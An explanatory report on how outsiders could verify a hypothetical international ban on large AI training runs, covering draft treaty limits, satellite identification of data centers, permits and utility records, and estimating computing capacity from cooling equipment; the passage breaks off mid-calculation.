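# Judging from Outside Whether a Data Center Is Being Used for Prohibited AI Training

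## What a ban on AI training would forbid and what outsiders can see

Checking a ban on AI training from outside means judging what the computers in a data center are doing without entering the building. The evidence consists of satellite images, heat, electricity use, grid connections and records of chip shipments. No such ban is in force, but researchers have drafted one, and any state that signed it would want to know whether the others were complying. Finding a large computing site is fairly easy because it is big, gives off a lot of heat and uses a lot of electricity. But a ban on training forbids a particular kind of work, and it is much harder to establish what the computers inside are working on.

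### Training, inference and the buildings that house them

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers called parameters. The largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. Training creates or improves a model by adjusting its parameters. The computer runs text or other data through the model, measures how far the output is from what it should have been, changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The first round, on huge collections of general data, is called pre-training, and later rounds that refine the model are called post-training. Inference is running a finished model to produce answers for users or other software, and it leaves the parameters unchanged. The same chips can do both training and inference in the same building on the same day.

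Those chips are AI accelerators, or AI chips for short: processors built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend series. One arithmetic operation on decimal numbers is a FLOP (short for floating-point operation), and the total number of FLOP in a training run is the usual measure of the run's size. Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia chip. A site with 5,000 H100-equivalents has the computing performance of 5,000 H100s, whatever chips it really holds. The size of a run then follows from a simple product:

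total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds

A few chips running for a long time can therefore reach the same total as many chips running briefly.

A large AI data center has long halls filled with racks of servers, which often hold eight chips each. Fast network cables connect the servers, because a big training run spreads one model over thousands of chips that have to keep exchanging results. Outside the halls are a substation with transformers, backup generators, and the cooling plant. Nearly all the electricity that enters the building leaves as heat, so more computing requires more cooling.

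IT power is the electricity used by a data center's computers and network equipment, excluding cooling and other building loads. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the whole facility's power divided by its IT power. If a site draws 130 megawatts from the grid and its computers use 100 of them, its PUE is 1.3. An outside observer can usually estimate the facility's total power roughly and wants to know its IT power. A site's footprint is everything observable from beyond the fence, including buildings, cooling, heat, power, grid connections and deliveries.

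### A hidden building and a forbidden computation

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) separates two violations that a verification system would have to catch. One is an unauthorized data center, which breaks agreed limits on the form, size, number or location of computing sites. The other is an unauthorized training run, which might exceed a FLOP limit or use forbidden data or a forbidden algorithm, and which can take place at a publicly known site.

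If the rule prohibits large AI data centers outside a list of agreed places, a violation would be a building at an unlisted site. Such a building takes a long time to construct and does not move, so an analyst who misses it in one satellite image has another chance in the next. A limit on capacity, such as a maximum number of H100-equivalents per site, is somewhat harder to check. Power and cooling limit how much computing a building can hold, but computing performance per megawatt depends on the chips, and newer chips deliver far more than old ones.

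A rule on how a data center is used poses a different problem, because cameras can't show whether the model weights in the chips' memory are changing, which is what distinguishes training from inference. Power draw is worth studying closely because it may fluctuate differently during training and inference, but a busy day of lawful inference can use as much electricity as a day of illegal training.

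Wasil and colleagues think energy readings could help. If a state can measure the energy reaching a data center with reasonable accuracy, it can convert the figure into an approximate number of FLOP, though they warn that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. Even a perfect measurement would not separate training from inference, since operations used for either count the same. The total does set an upper bound, so a site that cannot have performed 10^24 operations since January cannot have completed a training run of that size since then. This bound is useful for small sites but nearly useless for big ones, which pass that total within hours.

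Going inside a data center may not be enough either, because an inspector can learn little more about what the servers are computing by looking at them than by looking at the building from outside. Wasil and colleagues count data center inspections among the ways to detect an illegal training run, but add that the inspectors would probably need chips that log their own activity.

### The limits in a draft treaty

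Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) show how these kinds of rule fit together in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft agreement written out article by article. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI so far beyond humans that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the coalition of states that enforces the agreement. Scher and colleagues describe the draft's numbers as best guesses.

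The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. It also bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP, and it counts all further training of models that existed before the agreement as post-training. A state must report any run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts, and on-site inspectors from the United States and China must approve it. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no report or approval. These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by then between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set cautious limits because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous. They would rather limit models' capabilities, but no one can reliably predict those before training.

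A second set of limits concerns hardware. Any group of connected or co-located AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents may exist only in a facility that the state has declared to the coalition's technical body. Sixteen H100s fill two eight-chip servers and cost around $500,000 in 2025. The 16-chip threshold comes from the product given above. An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and about twice that in less precise 8-bit arithmetic. At half the 8-bit peak, 16 of them need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so someone who stays under the hardware limit can easily do a small run but would find a prohibited one very slow.

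An undeclared cluster above this hardware limit is a violation whatever it is computing, so the state that discovers it doesn't have to show that anybody trained anything. It doesn't have to prove intent either, because where unauthorized AI development breaks the training limits, the draft presumes that the aim was superintelligence. Arms-control negotiators have adapted rules to what can be observed before. Scher and colleagues point out that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left underground nuclear tests alone because they were hard to detect, and that the 1991 START I treaty kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites to make monitoring easier. Their draft has a similar provision, under which states should avoid mixing AI chips with unrelated computers in the declared facilities.

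The draft still relies on people and instruments inside those facilities to determine how the chips are used. Scher and colleagues expect power draw, heat and network traffic at the perimeter to give only "some clues about operations". For reasonable assurance, they look to inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and mechanisms on the chips. If these cannot rule out prohibited activity, the operator must switch the chips off.

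For everything outside the declared list, the draft relies partly on what arms-control treaties call national technical means, the satellites and sensors a state uses to check another state's compliance without that state's help. The draft's definition also covers cyber and signals intelligence, and Wasil and colleagues add informants, customs data and financial records. Under the draft, each party uses these means in line with international law, promises not to interfere with the other parties' means, and promises not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification. The promise not to interfere dates back to the American–Soviet SALT I agreement of 1972. The promise about concealment makes hiding a site a violation in itself, but an accuser would still have to show that a windowless building or a covered cooling plant was meant to deceive and not built that way for an ordinary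 reason, such as protection from the weather.

Scher and colleagues estimate how small a site outsiders could find, though these estimates are judgments, not test results. The table lists them beside the time a site of each size would need for a training run at the lower and upper thresholds. The times are based on extending Scher and colleagues' assumptions about 16 chips to larger numbers of chips.

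| H100-equivalents | Prospects of finding the site (Scher and colleagues) | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Hard to hide | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably within reach of intelligence services | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 16 | Likely to be challenging | 7.3 days | 2 years |

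The times for the biggest sites are minimums, because it is hard to use 100,000 chips efficiently on so small a job. The legal limit is 16 chips, but the smallest site that intelligence services could probably locate has around 10,000, more than 600 times as many. A hidden site just under that size could finish a prohibited run in little more than a day. Satellites alone could not enforce this draft, so Scher and colleagues rely on domestic authorities, sales records and whistleblowers for the smaller sites.

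Outside observation works much better against very large runs. A run of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the upper threshold, would occupy 10,000 H100-equivalents for more than three years. A cheater who wanted to finish in four months would need about 100,000, which are hard to hide. But outside observation becomes less useful as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a run that needed 100,000 chips would need only about 11,000 two years later. The draft tries to prevent this by restricting research into algorithms and more efficient chips, but that research leaves even less to photograph than training does.

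### Where things stand in December 2026

No agreement that limits AI training is in force, and public accounts of the 2026 talks between the United States and China mention no negotiation on one. The two governments have agreed to much less. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported after a September summit in Washington that they would create a channel for handling AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. The dialogue is also meant for sharing methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

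Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's account, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention training. Trump also spoke of "minimum guardrails" in a television interview, but he added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same report says he opposes strong regulation. The two are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs appear to be the main unfinished business.

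In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, Fauchet (2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers agree on common capability limits and stay below them until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior. Such a limit would be even harder to check from outside than a limit on training computation, because it depends on what a model can do. Fauchet wants a global agreement instead of Pachocki's proposal, but doesn't specify what the limits would be or who would monitor them.

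### From a picture to an accusation

The draft's numbers are therefore a test case and not a law, but they do determine what an analyst would have to show. To get from a satellite image of large buildings to the conclusion that a state is training AI illegally, the analyst would need to establish six separate claims, each with its own evidence.

1. There is a site. Images can show halls, a substation and cooling plant, but warehouses and factories share some of these features.
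2. It has this capacity. Cooling and grid connections limit the facility's power, PUE links that to IT power, and an assumption about the chips turns IT power into H100-equivalents.
3. It is running. A finished building may stand empty for months while its owner waits for chips or for electricity, so this takes signs of activity such as heat or power draw.
4. It holds AI chips. Other computers also turn electricity into heat, including those that mine cryptocurrency, and shipment or purchase records may be the only way to tell.
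5. It is training. AI chips that are busy day and night may be serving users.
6. The training is prohibited. Under the draft an approved run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP is lawful, and the coalition can grant exceptions even above 10^24 for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. The limit also applies to each run, so a site's total output does not settle the matter.

Small doubts add up along such a chain. An analyst who is 90 percent sure of each claim, given the ones before it, is only 53 percent sure that all six are true (0.9 to the sixth power).

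An accusation doesn't always need the whole chain, and the claims it needs depend on the violation. Against an undeclared site under the draft, the first, second and fourth claims are enough, because a cluster of AI chips above the limit is prohibited there even if nobody has switched it on. The owner of a declared site has already disclosed its location and the type and number of its chips. Nobody disputes that the site exists or is allowed to run, so the accusation rests entirely on the last two claims.

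## Finding and recognising data centers

The search for an unknown site usually begins with a written lead and then moves to satellite images. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, describes this process in the *Methodology* for its public database of large AI data centers. Its researchers collect names and places from company announcements, news reports, social media and other people's databases. They first learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi, for instance, from The New York Times. They also find some sites by accident, as when they were looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, and came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites.

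People looking for data centers need a lead because a building's large size is a poor clue by itself. *Toward Seasonal Guidelines for Robust Deep-Learning Sentinel-2 Building Detection* (2026) tested automatic building detection on free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, in which each pixel covers 10 by 10 meters. Their size made large warehouse halls relatively easy to detect, though simpler methods sometimes confused the roofs with the surrounding pavement. A program that flagged every large hall in a country would probably return mostly warehouses and factories.

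### Three marks of an AI data center

Epoch AI separates AI data centers from warehouses and factories by three things around the hall: cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation.

AI data centers need outdoor cooling equipment because their chips are packed so closely together. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips is a little over two meters tall, takes up about half a square meter of floor and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Fans and air conditioning can't remove that much heat from such a small space, so a liquid carries it out of the racks and the outdoor equipment releases it into the air. From above, an analyst sees either cooling towers, which have a few very large fans, or air-cooled chillers, which are boxes with many small fans. They usually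 stand around the hall or on its roof.

Backup generators, usually diesel, keep the computers running if the main power supply fails. They are narrow rectangular units in a row along the side of the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks. A substation lowers the voltage of power from the grid. In the United States it usually looks like a gray slab with boxes and cables on top, but in China a rectangular building often covers it and only the cables show.

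Hospitals also have backup generators, steel mills have substations and chemical plants have cooling towers, so Epoch AI relies on the combination of these features to identify data centers. A building's surroundings also help. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026), Krawec, a trained imagery analyst, notes that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse. Krawec also helped label the satellite images in Epoch AI's database, so the two descriptions of a data center are not independent.

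The image resolution needed depends on the feature to be identified. The table combines the requirements from Epoch AI and the Federation of American Scientists.

| Feature | Appearance from above | Pixel size needed | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared land, large halls | Bare earth, then a wide flat roof, often white | 10 m | Warehouses and factories look the same |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large round fans | 50 cm or less | Other cooling equipment with large fans |
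| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes with a grid of small fans | Under 30 cm to see the fans clearly | Generators, if the fans are too blurred to see |
| Backup generators | Narrow boxes in regular rows, without fans | 50 cm or less | Shipping containers |
| Substation | Gray lot with transformers, steel frames and cables | 50 cm or less | It may be indoors, or serve a neighbor |

The stricter figure matters for counting fans, because a fan one meter across spans only two pixels in a 50-centimeter image and a little over three in a 30-centimeter image. The Federation of American Scientists puts commercial prices for sharp images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so covering 1,000 square kilometers once would cost about $15,000 even at the lowest price. Analysts therefore scan large areas in free images and buy sharp ones only for the places that look promising.

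### The search of Madison County

Epoch AI's researchers had read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, but they had no address. They searched a large part of the county in Google Earth and noticed a big area of freshly cleared land. Zooming in, they found buildings that could have been data centers. The buildings matched an Amazon data center that they had already identified in Indiana, which convinced them that they had found another.

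The last step worked because Amazon repeats its designs. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) also uses repeated designs to identify hyperscale data centers, which are very large, typically 50 to 100 megawatts or more. The study started with addresses from commercial records, then checked aerial images for standardized buildings and campus layouts to confirm that each address belonged to such a site. The paper notes that this can fail if the address is that of another building on the campus, the image is out of date, or a new facility does not yet appear in any image or map.

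Both searches had a great deal of help. Epoch AI knew the county, the company and what the company's buildings look like. An analyst looking for a secret site might know none of these, and if a government builds only one such site, there is no earlier example to compare it with. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, it is doubtful that anyone can reliably find even hyperscale sites from scratch, because their buildings may look too generic.

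### Permits and other paper

Once Epoch AI has a location, it looks for documents about the site. American data centers normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel generators pollute the air, and the permit application lists how many generators are planned and how powerful each one is. The plans for one data center in Project Rainier, which Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic, include 238 diesel generators. Applications may also contain blueprints, the address, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned.

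Generators are a rough guide to a site's size because operators often install enough of them to carry the site's peak load. But Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers. Permits also describe plans, which can change. For example, the developer Crusoe cut its plans for the Goodnight data center in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three or four.

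These records exist because local law requires them and local governments put them online. Practice varies within the United States and far more across the world, and a government building a secret site would be unlikely to publish the permit. The public could therefore check compliance with a training ban more easily in some countries than in others. Outsiders could read about an American site in a county database, but they would depend more on images and intelligence for a Chinese one. Most of the sites in Epoch AI's database are in the United States.

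### What the substations at Colossus revealed

Records of electricity use can also help identify a data center. For example, the local utility published figures for Colossus, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Colossus occupies a former Electrolux factory in an industrial park, near a gas-fired power plant and a steel company, so an image of the main hall alone would have shown what looked like a factory.

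The utility, MLGW (2025), said on May 5, 2025 that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts from the grid, 8 from an existing substation and 142 from a new one. xAI had requested another 150 megawatts, and a second new substation was under construction to deliver it. The Federation of American Scientists study estimated the second new substation's capacity from an image. MLGW had earlier labelled a satellite image with capacities of 8 megawatts for the old substation and 150 for the first new one. The second new substation covered about the same area as the first, so the study inferred that it would also supply 150 megawatts, which matches the utility's statement.

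The inference was sound, but it depended on the utility having labeled a similar substation next door. The old substation shows the risk of inferring power use from a substation's capacity. The Memphis television station WREG reported that in 2024 MLGW's chief executive told the city council that the utility would raise a nearby substation to 50 megawatts and that xAI planned a new one of 150. If the nearby substation is the one that later supplied 8 megawatts, xAI was using about a sixth of its capacity. An analyst who added the two capacities would have got 200 megawatts, a third more than xAI was receiving.

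Construction of a substation can also start before the power is approved. In May 2025 the second new substation was already being built, but the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority, which supplies MLGW, had not yet decided whether to approve the extra 150 megawatts. An image from that month would have shown capacity that xAI hoped to use but might not get.

Looking only at the grid would have led to the opposite error earlier on, because the site was running on power that no grid connection would have revealed. Temporary gas turbines powered the chips in the project's first phase, before the new substation supplied the site, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025).

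Electricity bills come closer than permits or substations to showing actual use, because they record energy already consumed rather than energy that may be consumed. The Daily Memphian's *From partial records to massive bills* (2026) reports that xAI spent more than $50 million on electricity from MLGW in 2025, and that its use rose in April, when the company appears to have connected fully to the new substation. Local reporters obtained these bills, but a foreign government investigating a secret site would probably have to steal the site's bills.

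### Requests for power that may never be used

Large customers must ask a utility for a connection before they can receive power. Lists of these requests may reveal a planned data center years before it is built, but they overstate how much companies will build. A developer in a hurry may ask several utilities to supply the same project and build wherever power is available first, so one data center appears on several lists. Other developers apply without a tenant or financing because a place in the queue makes their land more valuable. Where applying costs little, developers have little reason not to make these extra requests.

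A second xAI site in Memphis, on Tulane Road, shows how uncertain these numbers are. The local utility, MLGW, received an initial request for 260 megawatts, which it did not study. The parties then discussed figures from 260 to 1,100 megawatts, and in May 2025 MLGW was still waiting for a final request. Someone adding up the power demand of planned data centers could reasonably have counted the site as 0, 260 or 1,100 megawatts.

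A request for power becomes better evidence as the applicant spends money on the project. An initial inquiry is useful mainly for deciding where to point a satellite. MLGW, the Memphis utility, requires a study of the effects on the grid for any new load of 5 megawatts or more, and the customer pays for it. At Colossus, xAI also paid for the first new substation and for upgrades to transmission lines. A company that has paid for all this probably means to use the power.

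Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026), which covers proposed sites above 100 megawatts, found that the record expansion in proposals continued in the first half of 2026. North America accounted for 64 percent of the planned power, down from 80 percent in 2025. Construction is a firmer measure than proposals. *AI data center build advances at full speed* (Arnold, 2026) reports that BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, counted a little over 23 gigawatts under construction worldwide at the end of September 2025, about three quarters of it in the United States. This capacity was spread over 831 sites, an average of about 28 megawatts each, which is well below the size at which satellite images work best.

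The queue for grid connections can omit real sites as well as list ones that don't exist. Uptime Institute notes that the largest proposals still involve generating all their power off the grid. Such a site needs no grid connection, so it may not appear in the queue, but images can show its power plant.

### A builder's timetable checked from orbit

The Federation of American Scientists study followed one site through its construction. In October 2024 Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. It said construction had begun and the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. A free Sentinel-2 image taken the day before the announcement shows the outline of the site and disturbed ground inside it, so the claim about construction was accurate.

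Images of the site contradict Khazna's next claim, made on April 21, 2025, that the steel structures were complete. On April 3, the foundations were still unfinished, with bare ground visible at the eastern end. Builders might have finished the foundations and the steel in the following 18 days, but images from May, June and August show that the steel frame was only nearing completion in late August. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". The opening date also slipped, and in April the company gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase. Large data centers typically take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, so the original schedule was optimistic.

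Khazna was exaggerating its progress, while a state in breach of a ban would be more likely to play it down. The same images would expose either, because construction passes through stages that are easy to tell apart: cleared land, foundations, steel frame, roof, walls and finally cooling and electrical equipment. An analyst with several images can tell how far a project has come and roughly when it might be ready. Images of the foundation stage are especially useful because the floor layout, which the roof later hides, may show how many rows of racks the builder plans to install.

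The earliest picture of Ajman, taken in May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units. Krawec knew what they would become, but an analyst who saw the picture at the time would have had no reason to think of a data center. The large white-roofed rectangle nearby, which might have attracted more attention, was a power station.

### Turbines that anyone could count

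The study's other case is the gas turbines at Colossus. xAI had sought a permit for 15, but an aerial photograph from April 2025 showed 35. After residents complained, the company began to remove the extra ones. By July it had approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October 19 shows 12.

This was about as easy as outside verification can be, because the rule concerned a number of large objects standing in the open, and checking it meant counting them. The photograph came from an aircraft hired for the purpose, which would rarely be possible over another country's territory, but according to the study, a satellite image could have worked equally well.

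Even here, the legal position was less clear than the count. The study says that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024 and calls the 35 a clear violation. MLGW's May 2025 statement described xAI's application to the county health department as still pending. Both accounts are consistent with 35 turbines on site, but they differ on how many xAI was allowed to have then. Anyone alleging a treaty violation would likewise need an agreed limit as well as a reliable count, and an image can provide only the count.

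### What images miss or misread

Some data centers lack visible cooling equipment, the most useful sign for recognising them. The standard building of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet Epoch AI says it can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more tightly, but for now a building without visible cooling equipment may still hold AI chips. Analysts can also misidentify equipment they can see. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, which made its estimate of the site's capacity inaccurate.

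Epoch AI finds data centers under 100 megawatts harder to locate, and the Federation of American Scientists study leaves out smaller ones because they may occupy existing buildings in cities or industrial areas, without the features that make a large campus recognizable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and concludes that this is too little for power use to reveal a secret site. In Memphis, a site that size would still have left a paper record, because MLGW requires a study for loads above 5 megawatts. But that rule is meant to protect the grid when customers apply openly, and it would not help against a government that controls the utility.

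Nearby power equipment can also be misleading. A substation next to a hall may supply the factory across the road, and a data center may draw its power from a plant many kilometers away. In an industrial park with several heavy electricity users, like the one in Memphis, an analyst may have to trace cables, some of which may run underground, or read utility records to work out which equipment belongs to which building.

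Images rarely reveal who is using the computers. AI companies rent capacity from cloud providers under contracts that are often secret, and Epoch AI notes that one facility may run many workloads at once or be divided among several users. Epoch AI lists Google as the owner of the chips in a Google data center in Omaha but marks the user, Google DeepMind, as speculative. Identifying the user matters for an accusation because the owner of a building might be complying with a ban while a tenant is not. A treaty could reduce this problem by holding the state responsible for everything on its territory, but investigators would still need to know whom to question.

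People can disagree about what counts as one site. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI groups buildings together if they are within roughly 10 kilometers of each other and have the same hardware owner or facility operator, whether or not cables connect them. A treaty that limited capacity per site would need a stricter definition, since a builder could otherwise divide one large data center into several that each stay under the limit.

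### How much of the world's computing Epoch has found

Epoch AI estimates that on December 3, 2026, its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in operation, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide because Epoch AI has to estimate the world total from chip sales.

Coverage has grown quickly. When the database opened in November 2025, it held 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By mid-September 2026 it held 86 sites with 44 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On average, the first 13 sites added more than one percentage point each, and the next 73 added about 0.4 points each. The comparison is rough because the world total was growing in the meantime, but it suggests that the easiest gains are over and that much of the remainder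 is at smaller sites.

Epoch AI's database shows how well outsiders can document a site once they have heard of it, so the 46 percent is not the chance of finding a secret data center. As an estimate of that chance, it is too low in one respect, because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later. Some of what is missing is at older or smaller sites that it never tried to list, and intelligence services have sources that a nonprofit lacks. More importantly, the figure is too high. 404 Media's report on the project is titled *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, but the builders of these data centers had mostly announced them, applied for permits or at least made no great effort to hide them. Nobody has published a comparable figure for sites whose owners were determined to keep them secret.

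### The doubts of Heim and Pilz

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers on AI hardware and policy, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, they think it is difficult to tell from an image how many chips a data center holds, what type they are or how much power they consume.

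Their earlier survey of the industry, *Compute at Scale* (2023), estimated that the world had 110 to 225 data centers above 100 megawatts and another 225 to 1,100 between 10 and 100 megawatts, and that only a small fraction of them housed substantial AI clusters. These estimates predate most of the AI building boom, but they mean that an analyst who correctly identifies a data center may still have found one without a substantial AI cluster. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, satellites probably can't distinguish AI data centers from others either, and may have trouble distinguishing data centers from other industrial buildings, though cooling may help.

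In its reply, the Federation of American Scientists study concedes that nobody can see chips through a roof. It defends images as an independent check on visible infrastructure and construction progress, and as a basis for broad estimates of capacity. Heim and Pilz could agree with most of that, since they were asking whether images can measure computing power and the study mainly shows that images can document buildings.

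The main disagreement is over estimating power consumption and telling AI sites from ordinary ones, and evidence since 2024 counts somewhat against Heim and Pilz on both points. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, told 404 Media that his team looks at cooling equipment first because it is a useful clue to power, which the team can then use to estimate computing capacity. AI chips also produce more heat than they used to, which has made outdoor cooling a better sign of an AI data center, with Amazon's standard buildings as the main exception.

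Heim and Pilz were right about the chips themselves. When Epoch AI has no direct information about a site's hardware, it infers the chip type from who owns the site and which chips that owner was acquiring at the time. For a Google data center that began operating in early 2026, for example, it assumes a mix of two recent generations of Google's TPUs. This is a sensible way to estimate the capacity of a company that publishes accounts and buys chips openly, but it fails when a site's owner is unknown, which is the case where a treaty would need it most.

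### Could anyone keep a gigawatt site secret?

Epoch AI is most confident about finding the largest sites. It argues that the location of a gigawatt data center is hard to hide because the cooling systems are huge and have to be open to the air, and because thousands of people from many organizations help build it. OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, had about 3,000 workers on site in July 2025 and covers 3.5 square kilometers. Epoch AI concludes that such a project would be much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project.

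This is convincing as far as the existence of a large industrial site goes. Among the data centers that Epoch AI tracked in 2025, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Removing one clue does little to hide a site. A site that stays off the grid needs its own large power plant, and a site with an indoor substation still has to get rid of a gigawatt of heat.

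A data center's purpose is easier to conceal than the site itself. Epoch AI's experience is with companies that wanted customers, investors and permits, and even so it needed a newspaper report to know to look in Madison County. A government could describe its project as a factory or an ordinary data center, and outsiders would then have to show that the description was false. Reusing a building also removes some of the evidence. Colossus went into an existing factory, reportedly in 122 days, so there was no new hall to watch being built. Observers could still see the added equipment, such as chillers, turbines and substations, and at gigawatt scale there would be a great deal of it.

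A more serious weakness is that a cheater could break limits as low as the draft treaty's with far less than a gigawatt. The 6-megawatt cluster of 5,000 H100s would reach the upper threshold in about 56 hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says a state that already had the chips could probably hide a cluster of that size.

For bigger runs, a state might link several such clusters. The same work gives the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centers of 5,000 each, and suggests a state could well afford this even if it made training 30 percent more expensive. It is uncertain whether training on that scale works well across separate sites, but Google has already trained its Gemini models across more than one data center. More efficient chips add to the problem by reducing the power needed. Performance per watt has been improving by a factor of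 about 1.6 a year, and if that continued for three years, computing that now takes 130 megawatts would take about 32.

Epoch AI's claim therefore holds for gigawatt sites but not for clusters like these. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly expects images to help find large hidden data centers, especially together with inspections of suspect places, but warns that the success of training spread over many small clusters undermines this approach. Whistleblowers and chip records, on which the draft treaty already relies for smaller sites, could still work in that case.

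## Estimating a site's size and activity from cooling and heat

The cooling equipment around a data center is usually the best outside clue to how much power its computers can use. Chips turn almost all the electricity they receive into heat, and the cooling plant has to remove that heat as fast as the chips produce it, or they would soon overheat. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), an engineering model of a cooling system, expresses the balance in one line:

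heat leaving the cooling towers = heat from the computers + work done by the pumps

The pumps appear in the equation because their work also ends up as heat in the water. If an analyst could measure the heat leaving a site, they could calculate the IT power almost directly. But an ordinary satellite image shows only the equipment, so the analyst has to estimate how much heat that equipment could remove at full capacity.

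### From fans to chips

Epoch AI makes this estimate with a model based on manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products. The inputs are things an analyst can see from above: the type of equipment, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. For an air-cooled chiller, the number of fans alone predicts the capacity fairly well. Two formulas then lead to the power of the site:

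IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling plant must also remove. Peak PUE is the most power the facility can use divided by the most its computers can use, while ordinary PUE is an average over a period. Peak PUE should be slightly higher because cooling systems work hardest on hot days. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 at sites run by hyperscalers and 1.4 at all others. Google's data centers averaged an ordinary PUE of 1.09 in 2025. Choosing the wrong default would put the estimate of the facility's total power off by about 17 percent, but it would not affect the estimate of IT power, which the model calculates first.

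The next two formulas convert IT power into computing performance:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak 8-bit FLOP per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

The server overhead covers the other parts of an AI server, such as ordinary processors and memory. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. For one recent Nvidia system, the GB200, their product is 1.74. If a chip uses 1.2 kilowatts, the overheads bring its share to about 2.1 kilowatts, so a building with 103 megawatts of IT power could power roughly 49,000 chips. If each performs 5 × 10^15 operations per second, the total would be about 125,000 H100-equivalents.

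The second conversion, from power to computing performance, is much less certain than the first when the chips are unknown. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes three buildings in Nebraska with an estimated 79 megawatts of IT power each. It estimates the computing performance of the first, which opened in 2024, at 40,000 H100-equivalents, the second at 48,000, and the third, which opened in 2026, at 111,000. The difference comes from newer generations of Google's chips. Even with a perfect measurement of power, an analyst who didn't know which chips were inside could therefore be wrong about computing performance by a factor of almost three.

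### Seven cooling towers in Omaha

For example, a sharp image of one of the Omaha buildings shows seven cooling towers beside it, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these, Epoch AI's model calculates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 15 megawatts per fan.

A permit document gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. Cooling engineers have a conventional unit for converting such a flow into heat, the cooling tower ton, which equals 3 gallons per minute or 15,000 BTU per hour (a BTU is a small unit of heat). The conversion goes as follows:

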